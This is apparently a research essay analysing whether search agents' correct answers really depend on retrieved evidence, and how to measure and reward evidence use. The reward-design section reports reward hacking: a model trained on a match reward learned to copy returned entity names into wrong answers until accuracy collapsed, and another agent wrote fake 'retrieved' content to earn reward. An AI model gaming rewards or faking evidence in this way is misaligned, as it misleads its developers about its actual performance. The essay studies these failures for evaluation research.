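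That comparison has a weakness because the 31% is an average over all claims, and claims a model knows about may be easier to search for even without expansion. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025) avoids much of this problem by comparing the improvement from expansion at different levels of model knowledge. The improvement was much smaller when the model lacked knowledge of the query, with a few exceptions, including keyword search on a biomedical benchmark. Rephrasing the query worked best when the model lacked knowledge, while adding keywords and likely answers worked best when it had enough. Both papers suggest that a model is more likely to retrieve an answer it already knows.

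This matters even when the evidence for retrieval is very strong. Liu and colleagues compared agents on 366 questions for which some had retrieved a document sufficient for the answer and others had not. Those that had were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. They conclude that agents almost never succeed without such a document, and that retrieval is not just a proxy for what the agents know.

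The 2.2% shows that agents rarely answered from memory after failing to find the evidence, but they may have known the answer more often than that. An agent that knows the answer can search for it by name, find the right document, and be counted among the agents with a 73.8% success rate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their result cannot separate skill in writing queries from "knowledge-informed querying".

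### Where do the queries come from?

*LiveBrowseComp* tries to measure how often a model's own ideas lead the search. For each query, it traces where the key information first appeared. The query counts as model-originated if the information appeared first in the model's reasoning, and as retrieval-originated if it appeared first in a search result. For example, the query "Ruth Okkonen architect" would be model-originated if the model had thought of her itself, and retrieval-originated if an earlier page had named her.

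For every model analysed, more than half of the queries were model-originated. The share rose above 60% in later rounds, even though agents had by then read more pages that could have given them new leads. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents mostly search from their own hypotheses rather than following what they find.

Some of these queries may depend on retrieval more than the label implies. If the model reads on one page that the library opened two years after the town hall, and on another that the town hall opened in 1931, it can work out that the library opened in 1933 and search for that year. The year first appears in the model's reasoning, but the model derived it from the pages. *LiveBrowseComp* does not explain how the tracing handled such cases, or whether a person or a program did the tracing.

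Many queries probably have more than one origin. *AgentIR* (2026), which proposes giving a search system the agent's reasoning as well as its query, discusses the query "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric". The agent had learned from an earlier search that an award in the question was a Grammy, and it used its parametric knowledge to suggest likely targets. Calling this query either model-originated or retrieval-originated would leave out part of what produced it.

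The written reasoning may also omit what the model recalled. A model might recall Okkonen's name without writing it, run a general search for the library, and write the name only after it appears on a retrieved page. Its next query would count as retrieval-originated even though the model had already recalled the name. The measured share of model-originated queries could therefore be too low as well as too high.

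Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, used a narrower measure that covers only the final answer. They recorded whether a model named the gold answer before it first appeared in any retrieved text. They ran one model on 200 questions from each of several sets of search tasks. On one set, OpenSeeker, the model named the answer before retrieving it in 20.0% of the successful attempts. Those attempts averaged 50.2 retrieval calls, but the answer first appeared, in either the model's text or a search result, after an average of only 2.5 rounds. Much of the searching must therefore have come after the answer had appeared.

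Deng and colleagues put together three samples of existing training data in which successful attempts averaged 30, 65 and 100 retrieval calls. The share that named the answer before retrieving it rose with the average number of calls, from 8.7% to 13.4% to 16.1%. Many retrieval calls are therefore poor evidence that the search supplied the answer.

This measure would be easy to add to CvT. A tester could set aside every match in which the model wrote the answer before the tool returned it. That would set aside cases where the model writes "probably Ruth Okkonen" and then searches for her. It would also set aside some cases where the model listed ten architects, including Okkonen, and needed the search to choose. It would miss any guess that the model kept out of its written text. Deng and colleagues report that human annotation supported their measure as a sign of answering before finding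 evidence, but they say it does not directly reveal what the model knows.

*LiveBrowseComp* measures whether models use answer-supporting evidence once they have retrieved it. DeepSeek v3.2 visibly used 32.2% of this evidence within three rounds, Kimi-K2.5 31.5%, MiniMax M2.5 30.8% and GLM-5.1 24.7%.

We can't tell from these rates what share of CvT's matches are false, because CvT covers only correct answers, for which the evidence-use rate may well be higher. The measure also shares a weakness with CvT, because it counts any evidence that appears in the final answer as used, even if the model had the same fact in memory.

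### Does checking a guess count as using the tool?

A defender of CvT could accept all this and reply that checking a guess is a good use of a search tool. A librarian who thinks that Okkonen was the architect may check a reference book before telling a visitor, and the book still plays a part in the answer. An agent that checks its guesses should also make fewer mistakes than one that doesn't.

The reply is right about agents that would change their answers in response to what they retrieve. When Kimi K2.6 went through the states, its candidates may have come largely from memory, but it tested them against the clues until one fitted. The search results helped determine the answer, which supports the claim that the model used the retrieved text.

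A match does not by itself support the claim that the model needed the retrieved text. If the model has only one candidate answer and would have given it without searching, the search makes the answer better supported but doesn't change it. But if the model has five equally likely candidates for a building's architect, it would be right only 20% of the time without a search tool. If searching raises that to 90%, the model needs the tool to answer reliably, even though every candidate came from memory.

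Some checks have little influence on the answer. On the question about Idaho, another open model, GLM 5.1, misread a clue and settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand. According to Liu and colleagues, it then explained away the remaining clues and answered "Himalayan Monal". Its 38 searches, one more than Kimi K2.6 made, didn't correct the mistake. If its first guess had been right, the same way of searching could have produced a correct answer with a match.

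*LiveBrowseComp* offers some evidence that agents often guess an answer and then confirm it with one or two searches. Many BrowseComp questions took agents only a few turns, which fits this pattern. These short searches largely disappeared on the newer benchmark, whose questions depend on recent and obscure facts. Its designers had also removed any question that one of three people could solve within 30 minutes, which could have eliminated some short searches by leaving only harder questions. But people took about as long on the remaining questions as on BrowseComp's, so a difference in difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation.

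CvT gives a quick confirmation the same label as a search that could have overturned the guess. A tester could tell them apart in the Port Ansel library case by replacing Okkonen's name on the retrieved page with another architect's and seeing whether the model's answer changed.

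## Can an answer depend on retrieval when nothing matches?

Of the 1,408 correct answers from Sun and Kazakov's self-distilled model, 1,203 are labeled correct-via-memory. Some of these probably still depended on the tool, because removing it lowered the model's accuracy on a sample of 200 questions by about 12 percentage points, roughly twice the model's CvT.

### How a dependence goes unmatched

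The simplest misses involve names. The tool may return an alias, an unusual spelling or an unconverted Freebase code while the model writes the gold answer. In the reverse case, the model writes the variant and exact match marks the answer wrong, so this error doesn't occur.

Some answers don't appear in any document, no matter which names the program checks for. Suppose the question is how old Ruth Okkonen turned in the year the Port Ansel library opened. The tool returns her year of birth, 1889, and the year of opening, 1933, and the model answers "44". It needed both dates, but neither response contains 44. Totals and durations cause the same problem. A yes-or-no answer isn't an entity, so it can't match even when the model took it directly from the page.

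Retrieved text can also help by ruling out answers. For example, it could show that two of the three candidate architects from the model's memory died before planning for the library began.

An early document may also supply only the next search term. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returned a passage that identified the governor as Linda Lingle but didn't mention her party. The agent put her name into its next query and found a passage that did. The first passage looks useless by itself, but without it the agent wouldn't have known whom to search for.

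CvT would still count this run as correct via tool, because the metric covers every tool response and the later passage contains the answer. It would not count the run if the agent had learned Lingle's name from the first passage and then recalled her party from memory, even though the tool would have helped produce the answer.

Elsewhere in the same paper, the agent reads at the first step that Lingle was Hawaii's first Republican governor since 1962, which gives both her name and her party. If both passages were among the first results, removing one would still have left the agent with her name.

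### Correct answers from text that lacks the answer

Many answers labelled correct-via-memory probably come from memory. *Sufficient Context* (2024) used a model to judge whether retrieved text held enough information to answer a question. When the text didn't, the tested models were still right 35% to 62% of the time. The paper attributes most of this to facts the models had learned in training, since they also answered many questions without any retrieved text.

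Its other explanations include that the model guessed correctly on yes-or-no questions, and that the text supplied one fact in a chain and the model filled in the rest. It also cites earlier work in which models got many questions right only with retrieved text, even though the text didn't contain the answer.

An experiment by Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, gives some idea of how much retrieval can help when the retrieved facts don't include the answer. They trained models to write down missing facts from memory before answering. On questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, which require combining facts from Wikipedia, their retrieval program removed every triple that contained the gold answer. The untrained model answered 24.2% of questions correctly without retrieved triples and 27.6% with the remaining ones. The accuracy of two trained versions rose from 30.0% to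 33.1% and from 30.1% to 36.2%.

Triples that didn't contain the answer therefore seem to have added 3 to 6 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from aliases of the answer that the removal missed but the scoring accepted. The paper gives no margins of error, so the smaller gains could be partly chance.

*Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) tested the effect of early documents by removing the one needed for the first step. On two-step questions, accuracy generally fell if the model didn't already know the missing fact. Accuracy fell less on longer questions, and fine-tuned models even improved on four-step ones.

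### Deleting one document at a time

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried to measure how often such documents matter. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Sun and Kazakov started from. It could search up to four times per question and read up to ten passages after each search. They ran it on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions usually require facts from two Wikipedia articles.

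The researchers deleted each passage the agent had read, one at a time, and let the agent continue from that point with the others still in place. This gave 23,322 observations but only 16,841 different pairs of question and passage, even though the agent was supposed to see each passage only once per question.

They then compared the original run with the run after the deletion in three ways:

- Δ_answer = F1(original) − F1(after deletion)
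- Δ_query = nDCG(original) − nDCG(after deletion)
- Δ_turns = turns(after deletion) − turns(original)

F1 measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of the gold answer. nDCG measures how highly the agent's next search ranked the documents that support the answer. Both run from 0 to 1, and a positive difference on any of the three lines means the passage helped.

The composite score is the sum of the three differences, each rescaled so that its lowest observed value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The observed ranges were −1 to 1 for the answer, −1 to 1 for the query and −2 to 3 for turns. A passage that changed nothing therefore scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, and a passage that scores above 1.4 counts as helpful to the agent.

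They also measured each passage's "static" usefulness by giving the passage and the question to a separate reader model and checking whether the reader's F1 improved. They counted a passage as bridge evidence if it scored above 1.4 but didn't help the reader, which was true of 8,331 observations (35.7%). The rank correlation between the composite score and static usefulness was −0.026, close to zero. Only 6.38% of the question-passage pairs contained the gold answer, so a rule that looked for the answer in each passage would credit very few.

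### What the 35.7% measures

The bridge share adds almost no information beyond the correlation. Only 3.30% of observations had positive static usefulness, while 36.85% had a composite score above 1.4. If the two were unrelated, the expected bridge share would be (1 − 0.0330) × 0.3685 = 35.63%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do this calculation and warn against treating the observed 35.7% as a separate discovery.

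They put more weight on a second comparison, which replaces the reader with the scores of two retrieval programs and gives a bridge share of 27.2%. They acknowledge that it leaves out the 58.8% of observations on which the two programs disagreed. Here too, the share is nearly what we would expect if the two measures were independent. Of the remaining passages, 72.9% had low retrieval scores and 37.1% had a high composite score, so 27.1% would have both by chance.

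A correlation near zero may mean that the two kinds of usefulness are unrelated, or that at least one measurement is poor. The reader was weak, with an average F1 of 0.017 with a passage and 0.012 without one. The composite score also looks doubtful, because it was above 1.4 for 34.0% of the passages that helped the reader and 36.9% of the rest. We would expect passages that help a reader answer the question to matter to the agent more often than other passages, unless the agent usually had the same information from elsewhere.

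The composite also counts effects unrelated to the answer. One extra turn adds 0.2, and losing a fully correct answer adds 0.5. A passage therefore counts as helpful if deleting it makes the agent search once more before giving the same answer. If deleting a passage lowers F1 by 0.3 but saves a turn, the passage counts as unhelpful.

On average, deletion slightly improved the answer (mean Δ_answer was −0.0225) and the next query (−0.0482), but it also added 0.13 turns. That increase may be slightly too high because every run after a deletion in the data lasted at least two turns, while some of the original runs lasted only one. The data therefore include deletions that lengthened a one-turn run, but none that shortened a run to one turn.

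Mukhopadhyay and colleagues withdrew a finding that might suggest harder questions depend more on bridge evidence. The bridge share rose from 22.3% in two-turn runs to 41.6% in four-turn runs, but they had grouped the runs by their length after the deletion. That length is part of the composite score, so grouping by it was enough to produce the trend. They also caution that all their results concern one model with one prompt and one search system.

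The passages may have had an effect even though the averages are near zero. Some may have helped the agent and others distracted it, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

### How much could be replay noise?

The answers changed often. At least 17% of deletions must have changed the F1 score, because Δ_answer ranges from −1 to 1 and had a standard deviation of 0.41. To interpret that, we need to know how often the score would have changed if the agent had continued from the same point without the deletion. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do not report such a control.

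They set the model's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most likely next token each time, and used identical hardware throughout. They accept that some randomness remains but don't expect it to affect conclusions drawn from tens of thousands of observations.

That is reasonable for averages, because random gains and losses tend to cancel, but not for the share of observations above a threshold. Suppose the deletions had no effect, but chance raised the composite score in 37% of replays and lowered it in another 37%. The average would stay about the same, but 37% of passages would count as helpful to the agent. Most of those would count as bridge evidence, because hardly any passages helped the reader.

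Runs can differ even at temperature 0. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. At temperature 0, the standard deviation of the success rate was between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points. We can use this to estimate how often two runs disagree on a task. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If tasks vary independently, this averages 2Ns² over N tasks, where s is the standard deviation of the success rate. For these agents, two runs would disagree on 10% to 32% of tasks.

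*MemCode* (2026), which presents a memory system for agents, reports much less variation. Six runs at temperature 0 on 1,540 questions scored between 77.9% and 78.7%, and the same formula puts disagreement at about 4% of questions.

The HotpotQA agent may be closer to the lower figure, since it makes at most four searches and gives short answers. But a different query or an extra turn can also change its composite score, even when the answer stays the same. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Replay noise could therefore account for anything from a small part of the 35.7% to most of it.

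Some later work includes the missing control. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether changing one action would have rescued a failed run. It also replays the agent's original action five times and subtracts that action's success rate from the changed action's. Canale and Soulis discarded runs with unstable outcomes, which left 103 of 143. Of the 65 runs that had originally succeeded, 24 failed in at least two of the five replays with nothing changed. Their agents may have used settings more random than temperature 0, so the rate for the HotpotQA agent could be lower. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a similar baseline, in which the same model makes one decision again and the run continues anew from there.

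The control replays also need to be compared with the original run, not just with one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment with simulated tool failures and made five copies of each. The copies of each state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at a low failure rate and in 20 at a higher one. The saved states left out the position in the random number sequence that decided when a tool would fail.

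Even with a perfect replay, deleting an irrelevant passage could change the next query, because the deletion shortens the prompt and moves later passages up. Replacing a passage with irrelevant text of the same length, instead of deleting it, would help separate the effect of its content from the effect of any edit.

Deleting one passage at a time can also understate dependence. If two passages name Lingle and the agent needs only one of them, deleting either has no effect. The share of passages that matter could therefore be higher than 35.7% as well as lower. *Causal Agent Replay* addresses this problem with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over different combinations of the other steps. According to *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of such methods, this approach can detect redundant events.

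### Do agents search for names they have just read?

In another analysis, which didn't depend on deletion, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues listed the entities named in each passage and checked whether the agent's next query contained them. Entities concentrated in documents supporting the answer appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for entities found only in other documents. *GRASP* (2026), a study of how agents search, describes similar behaviour. When the agent retrieved full paragraphs, its follow-up queries tended to repeat the original question with small edits, such as adding an entity it had just found.

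The fourfold difference may exaggerate how much the agent learned from the passages, because the comparison doesn't appear to exclude entities that were already in the question. An entity from the question, such as "Hawaii", would probably appear in both the supporting documents and the next query even if the agent had learned nothing. Each step also had only a few supporting paragraphs, which makes the classification of individual entities less reliable.

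The deletion scores are a poor way to identify the passages that supply search terms. Under a stricter cutoff (1.6), 3.2% of the entities in bridge passages reached the next query, compared with 4.5% in passages that counted as useless. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues explain that bridge passages name many unhelpful entities, which lower the average. But when they looked only at the informative entities, the result depended on the matching rule, and they call it inconclusive.

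### What looser matching can recover

When verbatim matching misses real dependence, a looser rule may catch it. A program could accept aliases, check whether a retrieved passage entails the answer, or use a model to check whether the answer follows from all the retrieved text together. The table shows which missed cases each rule should catch.

| Reason for the miss | Alias list | Entailment by a passage | Judge with all retrieved text |
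|---|---|---|---|
| Alias or spelling variant | Yes, if listed | Usually | Usually |
| Unresolved ID | Yes, if the list includes IDs | No | No |
| Computed date or total | No | Only if one passage is enough | Usually |
| Yes-or-no answer | No | If rewritten as a statement | If the judge sees the question |
| Other candidates ruled out | No | Rarely | Only if the text rules out all the others |
| Search supplied a name, memory supplied the answer | No | No | No |

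Alias lists need the fewest resources, but they can confuse different entities. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) links differently worded names to existing entities in a knowledge base built from facts that a language model produced. Of these links, 91% were correct and 9% merged two different things. With errors like these, CvT could count an answer as coming from the tool when the tool returned someone other than the person in the answer. Even a perfect list has ambiguous entries. "Okkonen" might mean the architect or her brother, and a short alias is more likely to appear by chance in a long web page.

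An entailment check requires the retrieved text to support the meaning of an answer, but not to repeat its wording. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to split an answer into separate claims and check whether the retrieved passages support each one. This should recognise "the library was the work of R. Okkonen" as support for an answer that names Ruth Okkonen. It should also reject many of the accidental matches that verbatim matching accepts.

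RAGChecker counts a correct claim as "self-knowledge", its version of correct-via-memory, if no passage entails it, on the grounds that the claim can only have come from the model. Okkonen's age is a counterexample, at least when the two dates are in different passages, because neither passage alone entails the age but the model can calculate it from both.

The measure also depends heavily on the search engine. With GPT-4 writing the answers, self-knowledge made up 3.4% of claims after a keyword search and 1.4% after a search with a stronger retrieval model. GPT-4's memory presumably held the same facts both times. Better retrieval may have supplied facts that GPT-4 used in place of its own, but it would also have returned more passages that matched what was already in memory. An entailment check attributes the claim to retrieval in either case. Because it accepts any wording, it can misattribute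 some remembered claims that verbatim matching would not.

Ru and colleagues compared their scores with human preferences on 280 pairs of answers. The correlation for overall quality was 0.62, close to the 0.70 between two human annotators. This supports using RAGChecker to judge answers, and *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025) later used its claim-level precision and recall to do so. The comparison doesn't test whether the self-knowledge score identifies where a claim came from.

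A judge that sees all the retrieved text can combine facts from it, such as Okkonen's year of birth and the year the library opened. Ying and colleagues used GPT-4o as such a judge to check the facts that their models wrote down before answering. It labelled a fact "subgraph-inferable" if it followed from the retrieved triples and "parameter-originated" if it didn't. Depending on the model, 80.3% to 95.8% of the facts were parameter-originated.

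That label rules out copying, but not dependence on retrieval. The same models were more accurate when they had retrieved triples, so the triples may have prompted them to recall facts that the triples didn't contain. A false fact can also get the label. The smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) had one of the highest parameter-originated shares, 95.0%, even though it was the only model whose accuracy didn't reliably improve when it wrote down extra facts.

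A judge of this kind can wrongly credit the tool in two ways. Like the other rules, it gives credit even if the model didn't use the retrieved text. It may also fill a gap in that text from its own memory. For example, if a passage names Lingle as governor but doesn't mention her party, the judge might supply the fact that she is a Republican and decide that the passage supports the answer.

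## What happens when the match becomes a training reward?

In one experiment, Sun and Kazakov added the matching rule to the model's training reward. CvT more than doubled over 250 training steps, but the model's accuracy fell to zero within the next 50.

### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so its effect depends on what earns a high score. The simplest reward a program can compute is 1 if the answer equals the gold answer and 0 otherwise.

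Sun and Kazakov used Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question. Each attempt gets an advantage:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes what the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.5 and the others get −0.5 each.

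If all four attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou et al., 2026) points out that one failed attempt may have found part of the evidence while another found none, yet a reward for the answer alone is the same for both. Developers therefore often add rewards for earlier steps.

Even a small added reward can have a large effect. Suppose all four attempts fail, but one earns a bonus of 0.25 for something else. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are again 1.5 and −0.5. The bonus changes the model as much as a correct answer would, because the attempts' rewards are otherwise equal.

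### A reward that a wrong answer can earn

Sun and Kazakov call their reward R-selfV, for "self-verifiable". It has three terms:

R = 0.25 × answer + 0.50 × variety + 0.25 × match

The answer term is the average of exact match and F1. The variety term rises with the number of different commands the model uses. The match term is the share of the model's calls that returned an entity that appears verbatim in the final answer.

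The match term does not use the gold answer, so a program could compute it even for questions whose answers nobody knows. For the same reason, a wrong answer can earn it, whereas CvT counts a match only when the answer is correct.

A question might be where the architect of the Port Ansel library was born, with "Port Ansel" as the gold answer. A careful model might list the library's relations, look up its architect, and then look up her birthplace. Only the third call returns the answer, so the match term is 1/3. In another attempt, the model might look up the architect, copy "Ruth Okkonen" into the answer and stop. That answer is wrong, but the only call returned an entity that appears in it, so the match term is 1/1, the maximum.

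The other terms should partly offset this. The table assumes that the variety term is the number of different commands used, divided by four.

| Attempt | Answer | Variety | Match | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three calls, correct answer | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Three calls, wrong answer that no call returned | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One call, wrong answer copied from the response | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.38 |

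The correct attempt still earns the most, but copying earns more than an honest failure. GRPO would therefore favour copying on a question the model never gets right. The real variety term probably penalised single calls less than in the table, because it later averaged about 0.51 when the model made one call per question.

### The climb

The model started with the same scores as the earlier version described above, including a CvT of 3.77%. By step 250, CvT had reached 9.57%, while exact match had risen only from 38.4% to 39.5%. The model still averaged three calls per question.

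| Label | Start | Step 250 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-via-tool | 133 | 338 | +205 |
| Correct-via-memory | 1,218 | 1,054 | −164 |
| All correct answers | 1,351 | 1,392 | +41 |
| KG-incomplete | 1,201 | 824 | −377 |
| Wrong-answer | 800 | 1,108 | +308 |

Correct-via-tool answers rose by 205, but correct-via-memory answers fell by 164, so the model gained only a net 41 correct answers. It may have started to retrieve 164 answers it used to give without a match. However, these totals don't show which questions changed label. Many of the 205 could be questions the model used to get wrong, offset by others it used to get right but now gets wrong. Comparing the two sets of labels question by question would show how much of each happened.

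The model's searches seem to have improved, since the tool returned nothing relevant in 377 fewer trajectories (those labelled KG-incomplete). But 308 more trajectories were labelled wrong-answer, so most of the improvement in searching did not lead to more correct answers.

At step 250, 24.3% of the model's correct answers had a match, compared with 14.6% for the self-distilled model. The self-distilled model was slightly more accurate, at 40.0%, but its CvT was only 5.8%. A developer choosing between them by CvT would pick the less accurate model. CvT is also weaker evidence for a model trained with R-selfV, because training directly rewarded it for producing matches.

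### The collapse

Between steps 250 and 300, exact match fell from 39.5% to 0. The share of answers containing the gold answer fell from 46.1% to 12.1%, and the average number of calls fell from three to one. Sun and Kazakov changed no training settings during this period. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds, and each run peaked at step 200 or 250 and reached zero exact match by step 300. They tested the model only every 50 steps, so the fall may have been faster.

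By step 300, exact match had fallen to zero, so CvT had too. The answer term had dropped from 0.41 to 0.0007, but the match term had risen to about 0.51, and the variety term was also about 0.51. With the weights above, the total reward was about 0.38, the highest at any tested step, even though the model no longer gave any exactly correct answers.

Sun and Kazakov propose that the model first learned, during the climb, to copy returned entities into its answers, and then to make a single call, copy any entity from the response and stop. The drop to one call and the rise in the match term fit this explanation. So does a fall in the entropy of the model's tool calls, from 0.35 to 0.21 nats between steps 200 and 400, which means that the wording of its calls became more predictable.

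Other measurements fit less well. With one call per question, the match term is either 0 or 1 for each attempt, so an average of 0.51 means only about half the attempts contained a match.

The answers at step 300 also seem to have contained more than a single copied name. About 429 of the 3,531 answers included the gold answer, but none matched it exactly. If the model had been copying one entity per answer, some answers should have been exactly right, especially since about 41% of the questions need only one hop. The model may have been copying whole lists, or its answer format may have broken down.

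The proposed mechanism also doesn't explain why the variety and match terms later fell, both to about 0.09 by step 400, when the total reward was only about 0.07. A model that had learned a shortcut to high reward should have kept receiving that reward.

GRPO can also become unstable without a match term. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied search agents that collapsed when trained only on whether their answers were correct. They found that wrong attempts often began with the same good search as correct ones, so penalising the wrong attempts also made the good search less likely. As training continued, the model became less confident even in its correct attempts and eventually produced nonsense.

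But the two collapses looked different. In the search agents, entropy rose sharply before the collapse, and the frequency of valid searches hardly changed. In Sun and Kazakov's model, the entropy of the tool calls fell, and the number of calls dropped by two thirds. Copying therefore seems a better explanation for the first 50 steps of the collapse, though a more general instability may have contributed to the later fall in reward.

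Other rewards in Sun and Kazakov's study also led to collapse. When they rewarded only the answer, using settings from an established search agent, none of the model's 3,531 test answers had a valid format. When they rewarded the answer and variety but not the match, the model began to misplace the markers around its tool calls, and exact match approached zero by step 250. Making the penalty for moving away from the starting model five times as strong kept training with that reward stable until at least step 400. Testing R-selfV with several strengths of the same penalty would help show how much the match term contributed to its collapse.

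### Error messages and a second call

Sun and Kazakov tried two changes to the setup, testing each on 200 questions. In the first, a failed call to the graph returned a message indicating whether the entity was missing or the relation was unavailable for it, instead of an empty list.

This did not prevent the collapse. In both runs with R-selfV, exact match and CvT were zero by step 150, and the model made about one call per question. Sun and Kazakov note that the added text may have affected the match term, since it gave the model more words to copy. Under the reward without a match term, the messages may have helped slightly. The best exact-match scores were 37.0% and 36.5% with them and 34.0% without them, a difference of only five or six answers on 200 questions.

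The second change set the match term to zero unless the model had made at least two distinct calls with non-empty responses. Three runs with this rule ended at steps 300, 350 and 400 without the collapse. The model continued to make three calls per question, and its CvT stayed above zero.

This experiment is the best evidence for Sun and Kazakov's explanation, because the only thing it changed was when the model could earn the match term. It shows that being able to earn the term with one call helped cause the collapse at that point in training. It doesn't show that the new rule is safe in the long run. A model could still look up the library's architect and its town, answer "Ruth Okkonen, Port Ansel", and earn the full match term. The shortest run also ended at step 300, soon after the original runs collapsed, so longer training might have revealed the same problem later.

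All of these runs used the same model, benchmark and set of graph commands, and Sun and Kazakov limit their finding to that setting. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Base, but with the self-distilled model's procedure instead of R-selfV. Llama stopped calling the tool altogether by step 50, and its exact match was 34.5% at step 100. Because both the reward and the failure were different, this run neither confirms nor contradicts the result for Qwen.

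### Other ways to reward the use of evidence

One alternative is to compare the retrieved text with the gold answer, as KG-R1's retrieval reward does. Copying "Ruth Okkonen" would earn nothing from that reward if the gold answer were "Port Ansel". *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* reports that KG-R1's accuracy on Complex WebQuestions rose steadily during training and then levelled off. The final model's top answer was correct on 65.3% of questions, and it retrieved a gold entity for 52.1%. Without the retrieval reward, those figures were 62.6% and 45.0%.

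This suggests that a retrieval reward doesn't have to cause collapse on this kind of graph. But it isn't a controlled comparison with R-selfV, because KG-R1 used a three-billion-parameter model and a different mix of rewards. When the researchers replaced GRPO with PPO, an older training algorithm, the agent found another shortcut and wrote fake "retrieved" content in the expected format to earn the reward.

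Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit with Wikipedia text. They rewarded the model for each search that retrieved passages supporting a step towards the answer, which raised average F1 on seven benchmarks from 51.3% to 54.3%. When this model and one trained only on answers retrieved similar amounts of evidence, they answered about equally well. The model therefore seems to have learned to find more evidence rather than to use it better.

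Another option is to credit evidence only when the answer is correct. In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) designed a reward that scores every correct attempt above every wrong one. A correct answer earns a bonus if it appears to depend on the retrieved text, and the bonus shrinks if the model could probably have answered without searching. Limiting the bonus to correct answers would remove the reward for copying a wrong name. Shrinking the bonus reduces the incentive to look up known answers, which a reward based on CvT itself would still encourage.

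R-selfV's match term divides by the number of calls, so any call that doesn't return part of the answer lowers it. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a study of chemistry tools, the reward measured only how many of the necessary calls the model had made, so extra calls didn't lower it. The model made an average of 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and 97% of its attempts ran out of calls before it gave an answer. Adding a penalty for unnecessary calls reduced the average to about three.

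In *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded the influence of retrieved text instead of a match. After each search, they calculated the probability of the model's actual next step with the new text visible and with it hidden. The more the text raised that probability, the larger the reward. A model that was already going to search for Okkonen would earn little for a page that named her, because it would probably have written the same query without the page.

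They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this evidence reward, with a reward for correct answers, and with both. They then estimated how often the model's reasoning relied on evidence that supported the correct answer and how often on irrelevant evidence.

| Training reward | Relied on supporting evidence | Relied on irrelevant evidence | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
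| Evidence only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

Unlike R-selfV, the combined reward improved accuracy substantially. The evidence reward alone made the model rely more on retrieved text of both kinds, and adding the answer reward made it more selective. The accuracy gain from the evidence reward alone is less certain, because the same paper reports an F1 of 0.429 for standard GRPO, almost equal to the 0.430 in the table.

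The evidence reward may still encourage some copying. If the model repeats an unusual name from a retrieved page in its reasoning, hiding the page makes that step much less likely, whether or not the name helps answer the question. That may be one reason the model trained on evidence alone relied on irrelevant text so often.

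## What does running the model without the tool show?

The matching rule uses only answers the model gave with its tool. To find out whether the model needed the tool, a tester can compare those answers one by one with its answers from a closed-book run, without the tool. This is the most direct test, but the result depends on how the tester removes the tool and how many attempts the model gets.

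### Four outcomes for each question

If the model answers a question once with the tool and once without it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Right without the tool | Wrong without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the tool | Right both ways | Right only with the tool |
| Wrong with the tool | Right only without the tool | Wrong both ways |

If the model answers a question correctly with the tool but not without it, that is evidence that it needed the tool. The opposite result suggests that the tool did harm. For example, a search might return a page about Port Ansel's town hall, and the model might then name that building's architect instead of Okkonen.

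Tool lift is accuracy with the tool minus accuracy without it. Questions that are right both ways add equally to both accuracies, so they cancel out:

tool lift = share right only with the tool − share right only without it

Lift is therefore lower than the share of answers that needed the tool whenever the tool does any harm.

Accuracy with and without the tool is not enough to work out how many questions fall into each of the four outcomes. Suppose a model scores 60% with the tool and 42% without it. If it still correctly answers every question it got right without the tool, it needed the tool for 18% of the questions. But if it gets only 2% of the questions right both ways, the smallest possible overlap, it needed the tool for 58%. The tester has to compare the answers question by question to find the actual share.

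### A worked example with 100 questions

Suppose a search agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and 40 of those answers contain an entity that the search tool returned. The tester then asks all 100 questions again without the tool.

| | Right without the tool | Wrong without the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the tool, match | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Right with the tool, no match | 12 | 8 | 20 |
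| Wrong with the tool | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

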